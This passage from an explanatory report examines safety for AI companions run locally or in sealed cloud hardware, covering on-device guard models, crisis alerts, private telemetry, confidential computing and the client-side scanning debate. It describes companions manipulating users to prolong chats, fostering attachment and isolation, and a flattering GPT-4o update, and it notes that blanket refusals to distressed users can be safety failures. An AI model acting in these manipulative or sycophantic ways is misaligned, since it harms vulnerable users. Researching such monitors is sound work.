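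If the second model confirms the risk, the app adds hidden instructions to the companion's input, telling it to acknowledge what the user said, ask about her safety and suggest help that matches the danger. If the message is ambiguous, the companion first asks what she meant. The instructions stay in place for later messages so that the companion doesn't go straight back to small talk.

Five psychologists rated simulated conversations with and without this system. The estimated chance of a proper response rose from 28.3% to 87.5% for the open-weight Qwen3.5-27B, and from 62.9% to 88.5% for GPT-5-chat. The system caught 92% of the risky conversations and wrongly flagged 15% of the safe ones.

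However, the second check ran on GPT-5-chat in the cloud. A private version would have to use the companion's own model or another small one, and the study doesn't show how well that would work. Qwen3.5-27B also needs about 13.5 GB at 4 bits per parameter, which suits a powerful laptop but not a phone.

The app should supply the crisis number itself, because a small model might invent one. It can look up the phone's region in a stored table of crisis lines and let travellers change the country with a button. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) describes a similar arrangement in Ash, a mental health app. Ash's classifier works separately from the chatbot and displays a banner with crisis resources whatever the chatbot writes.

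Finally, the app can offer to text a contact the user has chosen. It opens a draft such as "I'm having a hard night, can you call me?", which the user can edit and send. On an iPhone, an ordinary app can't send a text until the user taps Send. The contact gets the message from the user rather than a company, and the developer never learns that the user sent it.

### How small and fast a guard can be

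Running a guard model alongside the main model takes extra memory and time. *Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings* (Alfarra, Pinneri et al., 2026) paired a 1-billion-parameter Llama model with a guard model of the same size. The share of safe answers to harmful requests rose from 71% to 99%, but the pair needed twice the memory and slightly more than twice the computation of the Llama model alone.

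Another method, which needs less memory and computation, places about 100 trained strings of numbers, called "soft prompts", in front of every user message. They are trained to make the model behave as if a guard were checking it. In tests, they added less than 1% to the memory and less than 10% to the computation, and made answers about 20% safer on two of the larger models. On a recent Snapdragon phone, one version of the method lowered the score on school mathematics problems from 52.5% to 48.5%.

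The soft prompts taught the model to reply, "Sorry, I cannot help with this matter." That is a reasonable reply to someone who wants to build a weapon but a bad one to someone who is suicidal. Farinhas and colleagues argue that shutting down a conversation about distress can be a safety failure. Alfarra and colleagues outline a way to train a different response for each kind of risk, but they tested only the refusal.

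Other guards are small enough to run alongside a companion without much difficulty. Nakka, Dani and colleagues (2025) built *LiteLMGuard*, a filter for harmful requests, and timed it on three ordinary phones, the oldest a 2021 Samsung. ROOST's *Mila's Suicide Prevention Guardrail* presents an open model from Mila, a Canadian AI institute, that checks a chatbot's replies for encouragement of suicide. Pioneer's *GLiGuard* describes a general-purpose guard, and the accompanying paper, also titled *GLiGuard* (2026), compares it with six guards of 7 to 27 billion parameters.

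| Guard | Parameters | What it checks | Accuracy | Speed or hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLMGuard | 15 million | Harmful requests from the user | 94% | About 0.135 seconds on the three phones |
| Mila's guardrail | Small enough for an ordinary processor | Replies that encourage or assist suicide | Near-perfect on synthetic examples; caught about 89% of indirect or coded ones | Runs without a graphics chip |
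| GLiGuard | 300 million | General harmful content | Matches or exceeds guards 23 to 90 times its size | Up to 16 times faster than those guards |
| MindGuard | 4 billion | Signs of crisis in the user's messages | Catches 90%, with false flags on 4.1% of safe messages | About 2 GB at 4 bits |

The two smallest guards have narrow uses. LiteLMGuard would block a request for bomb instructions, but it isn't designed to recognise despair. Mila's model checks one reply at a time, without using what the user wrote. MindGuard is the most useful for detecting that someone is in danger, but it is also the largest.

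A small general guard model is a poor substitute for MindGuard. The MindGuard researchers' test contained 1,134 messages, about 42 of them dangerous. To catch 90% of the dangerous messages, or about 38, Llama Guard 3 1B also had to flag 71.3% of the safe ones, or nearly 780. MindGuard's smaller version would catch the same number with about 45 false flags.

*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) measured how often a guard scores a harmful conversation higher than a harmless one. Guessing would be right half the time. On conversations written by people, Llama Guard 3 1B was right 69.5% of the time, while Qwen3Guard, another open guard, was right 99.7% of the time. A developer who picks a guard for its size alone could end up with one that is poor at telling harmful conversations from harmless ones.

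Even MindGuard would raise enough false alarms to be annoying if used alone. At the error rate found in the test, someone who sends 100 harmless messages in an evening would get about four false flags, though the rate may be lower for ordinary chat. This is tolerable if a flag only makes the companion ask a gentle question, but not if it triggers a text to someone else.

Speed is harder to judge, because few researchers time their guards on phones. *MobileGrail* (2026) timed a guard that checks AI agents operating a phone. On a high-end Snapdragon chip, a 2-billion-parameter version typically took 4.7 seconds and used 3.67 GiB of memory. A smaller version took 5.6 seconds but used only 1.10 GiB. Five seconds before every reply would be a long wait in a chat, but both versions had to process screenshots, so a guard that reads only text should be faster.

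A guard also becomes outdated. Nakka and colleagues acknowledge that their filter doesn't keep learning and may misclassify requests unlike those in its training data. Crisis lines and slang for suicide also change. The developer can publish a new guard and an updated list of crisis line numbers without seeing any chats, but someone who keeps the app offline won't receive them.

### SHIELD and CompanionGuard

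MindGuard checks what the user writes. A companion can also harm a user who shows no sign of crisis, for example by making her feel guilty for going out with friends. Two research projects have built guards against this kind of behaviour.

Ben-Zion, Raffelhüschen and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Preventing Harmful Behaviors in AI Companions*, did not train a new model for SHIELD. They wrote instructions that make an ordinary language model supervise the companion. The supervisor reads the user's message and the companion's reply, then either lets the reply pass or adds a warning. It looks for five problems:

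- encouraging excessive attachment
- crossing boundaries or ignoring consent
- taking part in role-play that involves abuse or crime
- manipulating the user to prolong the conversation
- encouraging the user to withdraw from other people

The researchers gave 100 invented prompts to five models and had a clinician with experience as a psychotherapist judge the replies. SHIELD caught 38 of the 64 inappropriate replies (59% sensitivity) and wrongly flagged 22 of the 433 appropriate ones (95% specificity). With SHIELD, the share of exchanges containing an undetected inappropriate reply fell from 12.9% to 5.2%.

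Those figures come from Llama 4 Scout, which is far too large for a phone. Llama 3.1 8B, which fits on a good phone at 4 bits, caught half of the inappropriate replies and wrongly flagged about 7% of the others. Llama Guard 4, a 12-billion-parameter safety model, caught none. It detects hate, violence and similar content, and a reply such as "you don't need anyone but me" contains none of these.

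The researchers tested SHIELD on conversations with only one exchange each, and only one person judged the replies. They ran every model through an online service, so they did not test SHIELD on hardware an ordinary user owns. They warn that a supervisor that noticeably slows the chat may get switched off.

*CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a dedicated guard model called CompanionGuard. Before training it, the researchers, a different group from the one that tested Character.AI and Replika, had language models play users and companions in 1,300 invented relationships. Across ten companion models, an average of 9.8% of conversations turned harmful when the companion replied once, and 28.1% when it replied seven times. In 84% of the seven-reply conversations that turned harmful, the harm began after the companion's first reply, so SHIELD's single exchanges could not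 have revealed it.

The researchers then cut each harmful conversation at the first harmful reply. They labeled the text through that reply as harmful and the text through the previous reply as safe. They retrained Llama Guard 3 8B on about 17,000 of these examples so that it would learn to detect when a conversation becomes harmful.

CompanionGuard correctly labelled 73.5% of 857 new examples, choosing between "safe" and 13 kinds of harm. The same model without the retraining correctly labelled 46.7%, even with the list of harms in its instructions. CompanionGuard was good at recognising controlling behaviour but poor at recognising when a companion dismissed the user's feelings.

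It did worse on real chats. In one collection of 1,391 conversations, it was again right 73.5% of the time, but about 70% of the conversations were safe, so a guard that never raised a flag would have been right almost as often. Ren and colleagues' collection of Replika conversations was scored with F1, which falls when a guard misses harm or raises false flags. The retraining raised the guard's F1 score there from 30 to 59 out of 100, which is a clear improvement but still far from reliable.

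Training CompanionGuard took about half an hour on eight data-centre chips, and the paper reports no test on a phone or home computer. A good laptop could hold both this 8-billion-parameter guard and a companion model of the same size, but this would be difficult on most phones.

### Checks that phones already make

Apple and Google already run some safety checks on people's phones. Apple's Communication Safety, launched in December 2021, checks images a child sends or receives in the Messages app. If it detects nudity, it blurs the image, explains the risk and offers to help the child message an adult they trust. The analysis runs on the device, and Apple doesn't learn what the image showed or that the software flagged it. Adults can turn on a similar warning for themselves.

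Google's scam detection is closer to a safety check for AI companions because it analyses conversations. Since 2025, the Google Messages app has used an on-device model on some Android phones to look for patterns typical of fraud, such as a friendly stranger who gradually steers the chat towards money. The phone warns the user, who can dismiss the warning or report the sender. Google receives the recent messages only if the user reports the sender.

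These features show that a company can run a private check on a great many phones and act on the results there, but they aren't evidence that a phone can recognise suicidal intent. That is harder than detecting nudity, and often requires knowing what someone said the day before.

Parental controls can work without reading a child's chats. Apple's Screen Time and Google's Family Link let a parent approve downloads, block apps by age rating, set a daily limit and lock the phone at night. The phone enforces these rules, so they apply to a local companion even if its developer has no user accounts or servers. A parent could allow a 14-year-old half an hour a day with a companion and see how long the chats lasted.

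Apple also lets an app request the user's age range, which a parent can choose to share. A companion could use this to switch on stricter settings for a teenager without collecting a date of birth. It would work only if the parent had set up the child's account with the right age. It wouldn't help with an open-weight model on the family laptop unless the parent had restricted which programs could run there.

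### Alerts without a reviewer

Asking the user to tap "send" respects her choice, but she may be unable or unwilling to do it in a crisis. She could set the app beforehand to alert her sister if the guard detects an immediate danger and she doesn't answer an on-screen question within ten minutes.

The Apple Watch already does something similar for falls. If it detects a hard fall and the wearer doesn't move for about a minute, it calls emergency services and then messages the wearer's emergency contacts. Apple's related crash detection feature has caused false alarms. In the winter of 2022–23, emergency dispatchers near Colorado's ski resorts had to handle many automatic calls from the phones and watches of skiers who were fine.

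A companion would probably raise false alarms more often than a watch. If it wrongly flagged 15% of safe conversations, as in the study by Areias and colleagues, a user who had one safe conversation a day would trigger a false flag about once a week. OpenAI can have a person check such a flag before it writes to a trusted contact, but a local app can only ask the user. The app could wait until it had flagged two different messages and the user had left a question unanswered before alerting a contact, although this would also delay or miss some real emergencies.

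An automatic alert may also need a server run by the developer, because an iPhone app can't send a text unless the user confirms it. The server wouldn't need the conversation, but it would show the developer whom the app contacted and when. In the EU, alerting a therapist rather than a relative may bring the app under medical device rules. *Reaching the last mile?* (2026), a study of chatbots that collect health questionnaires from patients, concluded that automatically notifying a clinician would make the chatbot a medical device, probably in the second-highest risk class.

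The alert can also reach the wrong person. If the user named her partner as a contact and he has since become violent, the alert might reveal to him that she is distressed and confiding in an AI companion whose chats he can't see. A guard trained only to detect suicide risk would miss messages describing him hitting her, though a human reviewer might notice them.

In 2021, Apple planned for its Communication Safety feature to notify parents when a child under 13 chose to view or send a nude image. Critics warned that this could put gay and transgender children at risk from hostile parents, and Apple dropped the notification before launch. The child now decides whom to tell. A companion could give teenagers the same choice. For adults, it could name the person it would alert before sending each alert, and ask every few months whether that person is still the right choice.

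All of these safeguards depend on whoever controls the device. An adult can turn off the guard or run the model in a program that doesn't have one, and the model may be an altered copy with weaker safety training. A parent can lock the settings on a child's phone with a passcode, but nobody can do that on the phone of a man who is planning to hurt a former colleague. Local safeguards are therefore much better suited to people who would accept help than to people who want to avoid being stopped. The default setting matters for the first group because many people never change it.

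### Learning about failures without transcripts

OpenAI had no test for flattery, but it noticed within days that an update had made GPT-4o too flattering. A developer whose companion runs only on users' phones could miss such a problem for months. The developer can run simulated crises on its own copy of the model, which has the same weights as users' copies, but it has to think of the right tests.

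The simplest addition is a button for reporting a bad reply. The user chooses which messages to send and can delete names first. One good report may let the developer reproduce the fault. However, people report what bothers them, so someone whose companion praises his delusion is unlikely to press the button. The number of reports also doesn't show how common a problem is.

Anthropic's Clio, described in 2024, looks for patterns across conversations without staff reading them. Claude summarises each conversation and leaves out identifying details. Software groups similar summaries, Claude writes a description of each group, and the system discards groups that contain too few people. Staff see only descriptions such as "users asking for help with insomnia".

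Clio starts with conversations on Anthropic's servers, so a local companion can't simply copy it. The phone would have to write the summary and send it, and a small model might leave in a name or an unusual detail. Sending only a yes or no answer to a fixed question, such as "Did the guard flag a reply that encouraged self-harm this month?", would be safer, but even that answer is sensitive if the developer can link it to a person.

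Randomised answers reduce this risk. The statistician Stanley Warner proposed the idea in 1965 for surveys on embarrassing subjects, and Google and Apple have used versions of it to collect data from browsers and phones. In this example, each device tells the truth with probability 3/4 and gives the opposite answer otherwise. If r is the true share of devices with a bad reply:

share answering yes = (3/4 × r) + (1/4 × (1 − r)) = 1/4 + r/2

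If r is 0.5%, then 25.25% of devices will answer yes on average, nearly all of them falsely. A yes from any one phone has only about a 1.5% chance of being true, so it reveals little about its owner. The developer can still work backwards from the total:

estimate of r = (2 × share answering yes) − 1/2

The random answers make this estimate less precise. Its standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, for n devices is:

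2 × √(0.2525 × 0.7475 ÷ n)

| Devices | Standard error | Range that would contain about 95% of estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.7 percentage points | Below 0% to 5.9% |
| 100,000 | 0.27 percentage points | Below 0% to 1.0% |
| 10 million | 0.027 percentage points | 0.45% to 0.55% |

The developer gets a good estimate with 10 million devices, but with 100,000 it can't reliably distinguish a rate of 0.5% from zero. If an update doubled the rate to 1%, the change would be about 1.3 times the standard error of the difference, so the developer could easily miss it. Small developers therefore learn little from this method, and most companion apps that run locally are likely to come from them.

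A small developer could add less randomness. If each device sent the true answer 95% of the time, the standard error with 100,000 devices would fall to about 0.08 percentage points, but a yes would then have a 9% chance of being true. The device also mustn't randomize its answer to the same question again each week, because averaging the answers would gradually reveal the truth. It can store its first answer and repeat it.

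However many devices are included, the total counts the guard's false flags and leaves out the failures it missed. If the guard wrongly flagged a harmless reply on 1% of devices, those false flags would outnumber the real failures by two to one.

Another technique splits each answer into two numbers that are meaningless alone and sends one to each of two separate organisations. Each organisation adds up the numbers it receives, and only the combined totals reveal how many devices answered yes. Because devices don't have to randomise their answers, 100,000 of them would give a standard error of about 0.02 percentage points, slightly lower than 10 million devices would give with randomised answers. But users would have to trust the two organisations not to combine the numbers from individual devices, and a small developer would have to find a second organisation willing to take part.

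## Encrypted cloud services and the dispute over scanning

Many of the models that respond best to people in crisis, such as the open-weight GLM-5, are too large to run on a phone or an ordinary laptop. Confidential computing lets people use a model of that size on a company's servers without letting the company read the chat. But it also prevents the company's safety reviewers from reading it, which revives an older dispute about whether encrypted services should scan what people send.

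### Why end-to-end encryption isn't enough

When two friends talk on WhatsApp, end-to-end encryption prevents WhatsApp from reading their messages. Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues (2024) explain in *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* that this guarantee means nobody except the sender and intended recipients can learn anything about a message's content, including whether it contains a particular word.

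When a user writes "I don't see the point of tomorrow" to a hosted companion, the message goes to a model on the provider's server, which needs readable text to generate a reply. Computing directly on encrypted data is possible but far too slow for a chat with a large model.

Knodel and colleagues conclude that a cloud model can process encrypted messages without breaking the encryption guarantee, but only if no third party can see or use the content and the service uses it solely to answer the user's request. They recommend processing messages on the user's device whenever possible. They also rule out using the messages to train a shared model.

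### How a message reaches the sealed hardware

Confidential computing tries to meet these conditions by running the model in a sealed part of the server. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a white paper that the company last updated in October 2026, describes the system behind Incognito Chat. The message about tomorrow would go through these steps:

1. The phone obtains an anonymous token, which proves that the request comes from a genuine copy of WhatsApp without identifying the user. It then contacts Meta through a relay run by another company, Fastly, which removes the phone's internet address. Meta's system picks a server without knowing who is asking, so a dishonest employee can't easily direct one person's chats to a rigged machine.
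2. The phone sends the server a random number and asks what software it is running. The server's AMD processor has already calculated a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the software. It signs a report covering this hash, the random number and a new public key for the conversation.
3. The phone checks the report. WhatsApp contains AMD's root key, which lets it verify that a real AMD chip signed the report. It also checks that Cloudflare, an outside company, has recorded the same software in a log. The random number shows that nobody is replaying an old report. If a check fails, the phone doesn't send the message.
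4. The phone and the sealed part of the server agree on a secret key, which the phone uses to encrypt the message.
5. The sealed software decrypts the message, runs the model and encrypts the reply. It keeps no copy, so the phone has to send the earlier conversation again with each new message.

Without the signed report, called an attestation, the user would know that the message had reached a server safely but not what the server would do with it. Christakis's *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* proposes a similar "Sealed Mode", which would replace a company's promise with a technical constraint for chatbots' most sensitive conversations.

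An attestation identifies the software but doesn't show that it is safe, so someone has to inspect it. Meta lets eligible researchers examine the programs but keeps the model's weights and system prompt private. Researchers can therefore look for ways a chat could leak, but they can't see the chatbot's instructions. If Meta made the model more flattering, the log would show that something had changed, but not what.

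### What users still have to trust

Users have to trust the app because it handles their messages before encrypting them. Meta writes both WhatsApp and its server software, and a malicious update to the app could copy a message before encrypting it. A companion app with a local model poses the same risk.

Users also have to trust the companies that make the chips. Meta doesn't try to defend against attacks in which AMD or Nvidia colludes, and its white paper acknowledges some weaknesses in the hardware. AMD doesn't promise to stop certain side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from clues such as how a program uses memory. Nvidia's H100 chips don't encrypt their own memory or the fast links between chips. Meta argues that the chips' packaging and the speed of the links make both hard to tap.

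Researchers have broken this kind of protection with cheap equipment. In 2025, a team from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham built a device for about $50 that sits between a processor and its memory. Their attack, Battering RAM, used the device to defeat protections on Intel and AMD servers with an older type of memory. The same year, researchers led by Georgia Tech and Purdue published TEE.fail, an attack on servers with newer memory that used less than $1,000 of equipment. They extracted keys that let them forge attestations, so a user's device could accept an unprotected machine as a protected one.

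Both attacks require physical access to a server, which rules out most hackers but not the company that owns it. Meta logs the identities of the servers it authorises, which should make it harder to use a key stolen from a chip elsewhere but wouldn't stop Meta from attacking its own machines. Unmitigated Risk (2026), a blog whose author supports confidential computing, warns that the technology's record of vulnerabilities grows every year.

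Even so, sealed hardware is a large improvement for someone worried about contractors, advertising or the sale of a company. An employee can read an ordinary chat by opening a transcript, but reading a sealed one would take an attack on the hardware or a change to software that outsiders can inspect. If Character.AI had used a system that stored nothing, its bankruptcy would not have put years of conversations up for sale.

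Sealed processing adds little overhead for large models. Biderman and colleagues compared it with ordinary processing on an H100 and averaged the results across different numbers of simultaneous requests. Sealing the hardware reduced the number of requests a 3-billion-parameter model could handle by 22%, but by only 0.3% for a 32-billion-parameter model. The overhead comes mainly from encrypting data as it moves between the processor and the graphics chip, and a large model spends a larger share of its time calculating. Checking the hardware also added 2 to 6 seconds at the start of a chat.

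Those results depend on careful engineering. *Proof-of-Concept for Private Local-to-Cloud LLM Chat via Trusted Execution Environments* reports that unadapted standard software took 1.87 times as long to run inside sealed hardware. After the researchers optimised it, the delay was about 1% for models with more than 30 billion parameters. Biderman and colleagues' version was an unaudited research prototype. Because it ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud with some closed software, its users still had to trust Microsoft.

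### Confer, Apple and Meta

Confer is a chatbot from Moxie Marlinspike, who founded the encrypted messaging app Signal. heise online's *Confer* explains that users sign in with a passkey, a login credential held on their device, and that Confer derives further keys from it that the company cannot see. The server runs the model in sealed hardware. Confer publishes its source code, but heise online could not determine which model the chatbot used.

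Apple's Private Cloud Compute serves Apple's own AI features. According to Unmitigated Risk's *A CA Built for the Threat Model We Actually Have*, Apple publishes every version of the server software it uses, and the user's device decides whether to trust each server. Apple also designs the chips, so users depend on fewer companies but must trust Apple with more of the system.

Meta's Incognito Chat is the closest of these to a private companion from a large company. The Next Web's *Meta launches Incognito Chat on WhatsApp* points out that the chat's disappearing messages also limit what someone can learn from a compromised phone. But a companion that forgets everything at the end of a session can't have much of a relationship with its user. Will Cathcart, the head of WhatsApp, said the app might later let people keep some conversations, according to *WhatsApp Adds Meta AI Chats That Are Built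 to Be Fully Private*.

| Service | Who can read the chat | What the company stores | Safeguards that still run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confer | The user; not Confer, if the sealed hardware works | Chat history, encrypted with the user's keys | The model's own refusals and crisis advice |
| Private Cloud Compute | The user; not Apple, if its servers work as designed | No requests or replies after the server has answered | The model's training and any filters in the sealed software |
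| Incognito Chat | The user; not Meta, if the sealed hardware works | No conversation | Automated checks and refusals; the chatbot can stop responding |

None of these services has staff who can open a worrying conversation. Someone who moves to one from ChatGPT therefore loses OpenAI's reviewers, as they would with a local model, but may get a much better model than a local one.

The safeguards also vary with the model. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *What if your chatbot was end-to-end encrypted?* warned that the free version of Confer might refuse questions on subjects censored in China. Such refusals would restrict what users can discuss, even on a private service, without helping someone in crisis.

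A company can also withdraw encryption. Meta removed end-to-end encrypted chats from Instagram on May 8, 2026, five days before it announced Incognito Chat, as Malwarebytes' *Meta's confusing new approach to chat privacy* points out. Users of a sealed companion cannot keep it running if its provider makes a similar decision.

### Meta's promises for Muse

In August 2026, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that people should have a "fully private mode for personal agents", which even Meta could not see into. Meta's agent, Muse, didn't yet have one. Fried (2026) reported in *Meta needs you to believe it cares about privacy* on September 25 that Muse gave each user a separate virtual computer and that an option to shut Meta out was coming soon. Meta could use interactions with Muse to train its models by default, but users could turn this off.

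A separate virtual computer doesn't make Muse private, since whoever runs the physical machine can normally look inside. Even the promised option would protect an agent less than a chatbot, because an agent must deal with other companies. If Muse books a therapy appointment, the clinic learns about it. Zuckerberg also expects Meta to earn a small fee from transactions, so Meta would presumably need some record of a purchase to charge for it.

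The default setting matters most for someone who starts using Muse for errands and later confides in it, because they may never have thought about privacy when they were only asking it to compare train times.

### Safety checks inside the seal

A classifier can read a message inside sealed hardware, just as the companion can. Meta's system includes classifiers and thresholds for them, and Meta designed it to hide the results from its own staff. The system also hides the amount of data sent to a classifier, since a change in traffic could reveal that a message had triggered a flag.

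*The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats*, the Cross-Border Data Forum's summary of an article by the law professors Theodore Christakis and Peter Swire, describes the result for the provider as "cannot read, cannot moderate", while automated moderation continues inside. Christakis and Swire also discuss the principle of "no knowledge, no liability". This could give companies a less admirable reason to seal their chatbots, because a provider that can't read a threat can't be asked why it didn't report it, as OpenAI was after Tumbler Ridge.

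How well automated moderation protects someone depends on what the chatbot does after a flag. According to Chan (2026), in *Meta launches WhatsApp 'incognito' mode to address privacy concerns for AI chats*, Cathcart said Incognito Chat would offer helpful information if it could, then refuse to answer, and "eventually even just stop interacting with the user completely". This approach is sensible when someone keeps asking how to make a weapon, but it would be a poor response to someone who keeps saying they want to die, particularly when no reviewer will follow up.

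Sealed chats may also leave no evidence of harm. Cybersecurity expert Alan Woodward, quoted by MyJoyOnline, supports private AI conversations but worries about accountability if the AI leads people astray. A friend found Sophie Rottenberg's ChatGPT conversations because they were still on her laptop. If they had disappeared, her family might never have known what she had told it. WhatsApp lets people export a record of what they send to Private Processing, but they have to turn this on in advance, and the record omits messages that are no longer available.

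To involve another person, the designers have to deliberately let some information leave the sealed system. Meta already does this for web searches. When the chatbot needs current information, the sealed software writes a search query and sends it as readable text to Meta, which passes it to a search company. Meta limits each query to 100 characters and each user message to five queries, and doesn't attach the user's identity. Users can see the queries and turn searching off.

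This opening is small, but the sentence "I don't see the point of tomorrow" is only 33 characters long. Meta relies on the model to leave out anything unnecessary, and the model can make mistakes.

A sealed companion could similarly alert a trusted contact. A user could name her sister in advance, and the software would encrypt a short message that only the sister's phone could open. Meta would deliver the alert without being able to read it. This seems compatible with the definition used by Knodel and colleagues, because the user would have chosen her sister as a recipient. Telling Meta that the user was at risk would break the guarantee, even if Meta never saw the conversation.

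Meta might still infer something from seeing that the software had sent an alert. Sending regular dummy messages could hide this, but would make the design more complicated. As with a local alert, no trained person would check for a false alarm before the message reached the sister.

The companion could ask, "Would you like a trained person to read this conversation?" and send it for human review only if the user agreed. ABC News' *Meta says it will alert parents if teen AI chats suggest suicide* (2026) reports that Meta offers parental alerts elsewhere, but an alert here would need a separate way to send information out of the sealed software. Meta hides the user's identity from that software, so it could detect a threat but not identify the user to the police. Automatic police referrals would therefore require removing the anonymous login as well as opening the chat.

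### Apple's plan to scan photos

Letting software inspect private messages and report some of them without the sender's agreement would be much like client-side scanning. The best-known plan for such scanning came from Apple.

In August 2021, Apple announced that iPhones in the US would check photos for known child sexual abuse material before uploading them to iCloud, its online storage service. The phone would calculate a hash of each photo that stayed the same after small changes such as resizing, and compare it with a list of hashes from child-safety organisations. Apple would include a hash only if organisations in at least two countries had supplied it.

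The phone would attach an encrypted record of the comparison to each photo. Apple could decrypt the records of matching photos only once an account had about 30 matches. Its staff would then check the images and report confirmed abuse to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearing house for such reports. Apple estimated the chance of wrongly flagging an account at less than one in a trillion per year.

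Within two weeks, researchers had extracted the matching program from an iPhone and created different images with the same hash. Apple had planned further checks to catch such fakes, but the demonstration damaged confidence in the system. Many critics were more worried that governments would add other material to the list. Apple paused the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022. In August 2023, it told a child-safety group that scanning for one type of content could lead to bulk surveillance, much as its critics had argued.

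### "Bugs in Our Pockets" and the reply

The most influential critique was *Bugs in Our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021). Its 14 authors were computer security experts, including Whitfield Diffie and Ronald Rivest, two of the inventors of modern public-key cryptography. They argued that scanning on a device could have the same effect as wiretapping everyone, because it examines people's private data even when nobody suspects them of wrongdoing.

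They also argued that the system would be easy to extend. A phone that can search for abuse images can also search for political leaflets if someone changes the list of hashes, and the phone's owner can't tell from the hashes which images they match. Limiting the search to uploaded photos is only a policy, which a later update could change. The scanner would also give hackers another program to attack, while determined criminals would learn to evade it.

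Supporters of scanning could point to a serious problem. NCMEC received 36.2 million reports of suspected child sexual exploitation in 2023, most of them from technology companies. The number fell to 20.5 million in 2024, partly because of a new way of grouping related reports, but NCMEC also blamed the spread of end-to-end encryption. These totals don't measure how many children were rescued, though some reports do lead to a rescue.

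Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, technical directors at the British intelligence agency GCHQ and its cybersecurity arm, replied to the critics in *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms* (2022). They argued that engineers could reduce many of the risks, for example by having several child-protection groups in different countries approve the list and letting outsiders check that every phone used the same one. They also thought the debate treated very different crimes as a single problem.

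One of their suggestions, particularly relevant to companions, is that a language model on a child's phone could look for signs of grooming, warn the child and encourage them to report the conversation. The child would decide whether anyone else saw it, as with Apple's existing warning about nude images. This would be far less intrusive than Apple's plan because the software would never report the user to anyone.

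Levy and Robinson's safeguards work better against a secret change to the list than against a public law. If a government passes a law requiring phones to search for banned political material, independent auditors can confirm only that the phones comply with it.

### The proposals in Europe and Britain

In May 2022, the European Commission proposed a law that would let authorities order messaging services to detect child sexual abuse material. The orders could cover known images, new images and attempts to groom children, and encrypted services were not exempt. Opponents called the proposal "chat control".

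The European Parliament's negotiating position, adopted in November 2023, excluded end-to-end encrypted messages and limited detection orders to people or groups already under suspicion. EU member states took until November 2025 to agree on theirs, which dropped mandatory detection. A temporary exemption from EU privacy law, due to expire on April 3, 2026, let companies scan voluntarily, and member states wanted to make it permanent. The two positions differed on how much voluntary scanning to allow, but neither would have forced an encrypted service to scan everyone's messages.

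Britain's Online Safety Act, passed in 2023, lets the regulator, Ofcom, require a service to use approved technology to find child sexual abuse material, including in private messages. Signal and WhatsApp said they would leave the UK rather than weaken their encryption. Just before the law passed, a minister told Parliament that Ofcom could require scanning only where it was technically feasible and the technology met minimum accuracy standards. The power remained in the law, and Ofcom began consulting on those standards in December 2024.

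The UK also has a power unrelated to scanning for abuse. The Investigatory Powers Act of 2016 lets the government secretly order a company to change how its system works, as the blog Cryptography Engineering explains. In early 2025, newspapers reported that Apple had received such an order for access to encrypted iCloud backups. Apple stopped offering its strongest backup encryption to new users in the UK. US officials said in August that Britain had agreed to drop the demand, but in October the *Financial Times* reported a new order limited to British users.

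A secret order would be harder to carry out on a service whose software outsiders inspect. Meta could change its sealed software to copy conversations, but phones would connect only if the new version appeared in Cloudflare's log. Researchers could then look for the change, though they might not find it quickly, because Meta can delay releasing some security fixes, typically for up to 90 days. A government could also order Meta to change WhatsApp itself, which the log doesn't cover.

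### How far the arguments apply to companions

The fear that governments will expand scanning applies to AI companions at least as strongly as it does to messages. People tell companions about affairs, drug use, their sexuality and what they think of the government. A classifier that detects suicidal thoughts can be made to detect any of these just by retraining it. In a country that punishes homosexuality, a system built to alert a user's sister to a crisis could also be used to report gay users to the police.

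Other parts of the encryption debate apply less well to AI companions, because the provider supplies the software at the other end of the chat. When a provider checks the companion's replies for encouragement of suicide, it is checking its own product rather than spying on a second person. It can do this inside the encrypted system without reporting anything about the user, so the strongest objections to scanning don't apply.

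But companion chats lack a safeguard that encrypted messaging has, because no second person takes part. Someone who receives a threat on WhatsApp can report it, which sends WhatsApp the latest messages from the chat. When a user threatens someone in a chat with a companion, the person in danger doesn't know that the conversation exists, so the user is the only human who could report it.

Suicidal thoughts also have no equivalent of Apple's list of known abuse images, so software has to interpret what a person writes instead of checking for a match, which produces many more errors. When Apple chose its threshold of 30 matches, it assumed that the phone would wrongly match one photo in a million. At that rate, someone with 100,000 innocent photos would expect 0.1 false matches, so reaching 30 by accident would be almost impossible.

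The same threshold would offer hardly any protection against a text classifier's mistakes. At MindGuard's error rate, someone who sent 100 harmless messages a day would reach 30 false flags in about a week.

Waiting for 30 flags would also make no sense in a real crisis, since the user might send only one clear message. The closest comparison is therefore the EU's proposal to detect grooming, which also depends on interpreting language. Scientists criticised grooming detection, along with other parts of the proposal, for its likely errors.

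The biggest difference is that scanning for abuse images is meant to protect children, while a false match harms the phone's owner. In 2022, *The New York Times* reported that a father in San Francisco had photographed his toddler's infection for a doctor. Google flagged the images as abuse, closed his account, and refused to restore it even after the police had cleared him. He could not have declined the scan, and letting people decline would defeat its purpose because abusers would do so.

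When software scans for signs of self-harm, the user it is meant to protect is also the one who suffers if it is wrong. A false alarm may bring a frightened relative or the police to her door, and she may stop confiding in anyone. That risk weakens the case for scanning her conversations without permission, but the protection gives her a reason to agree to it. Providers can therefore make alerts optional without defeating their purpose, as OpenAI did with Trusted Contact. Some people who need help will decline, though mandatory alerts would probably drive some of them to a companion without alerts.

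Threats against other people raise the same problem as abuse images, because the person planning an attack has no reason to consent. If Darren Zhou had used a sealed chat to describe his plan to kill his former girlfriend, OpenAI could not have reported him to the FBI. Better engineering doesn't remove this drawback of sealing conversations.

Mandatory scanning would sacrifice a lot of privacy to prevent such cases. Every user would lose the guarantee that nobody else could learn what they had written, and nearly all the people flagged would be harmless. Someone planning violence could also avoid scanning by downloading an open-weight model. The users least likely to switch would be those who had nothing to hide from the police but had confided in their companion because they believed it was private.

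## Which legal duties reach a locally run companion

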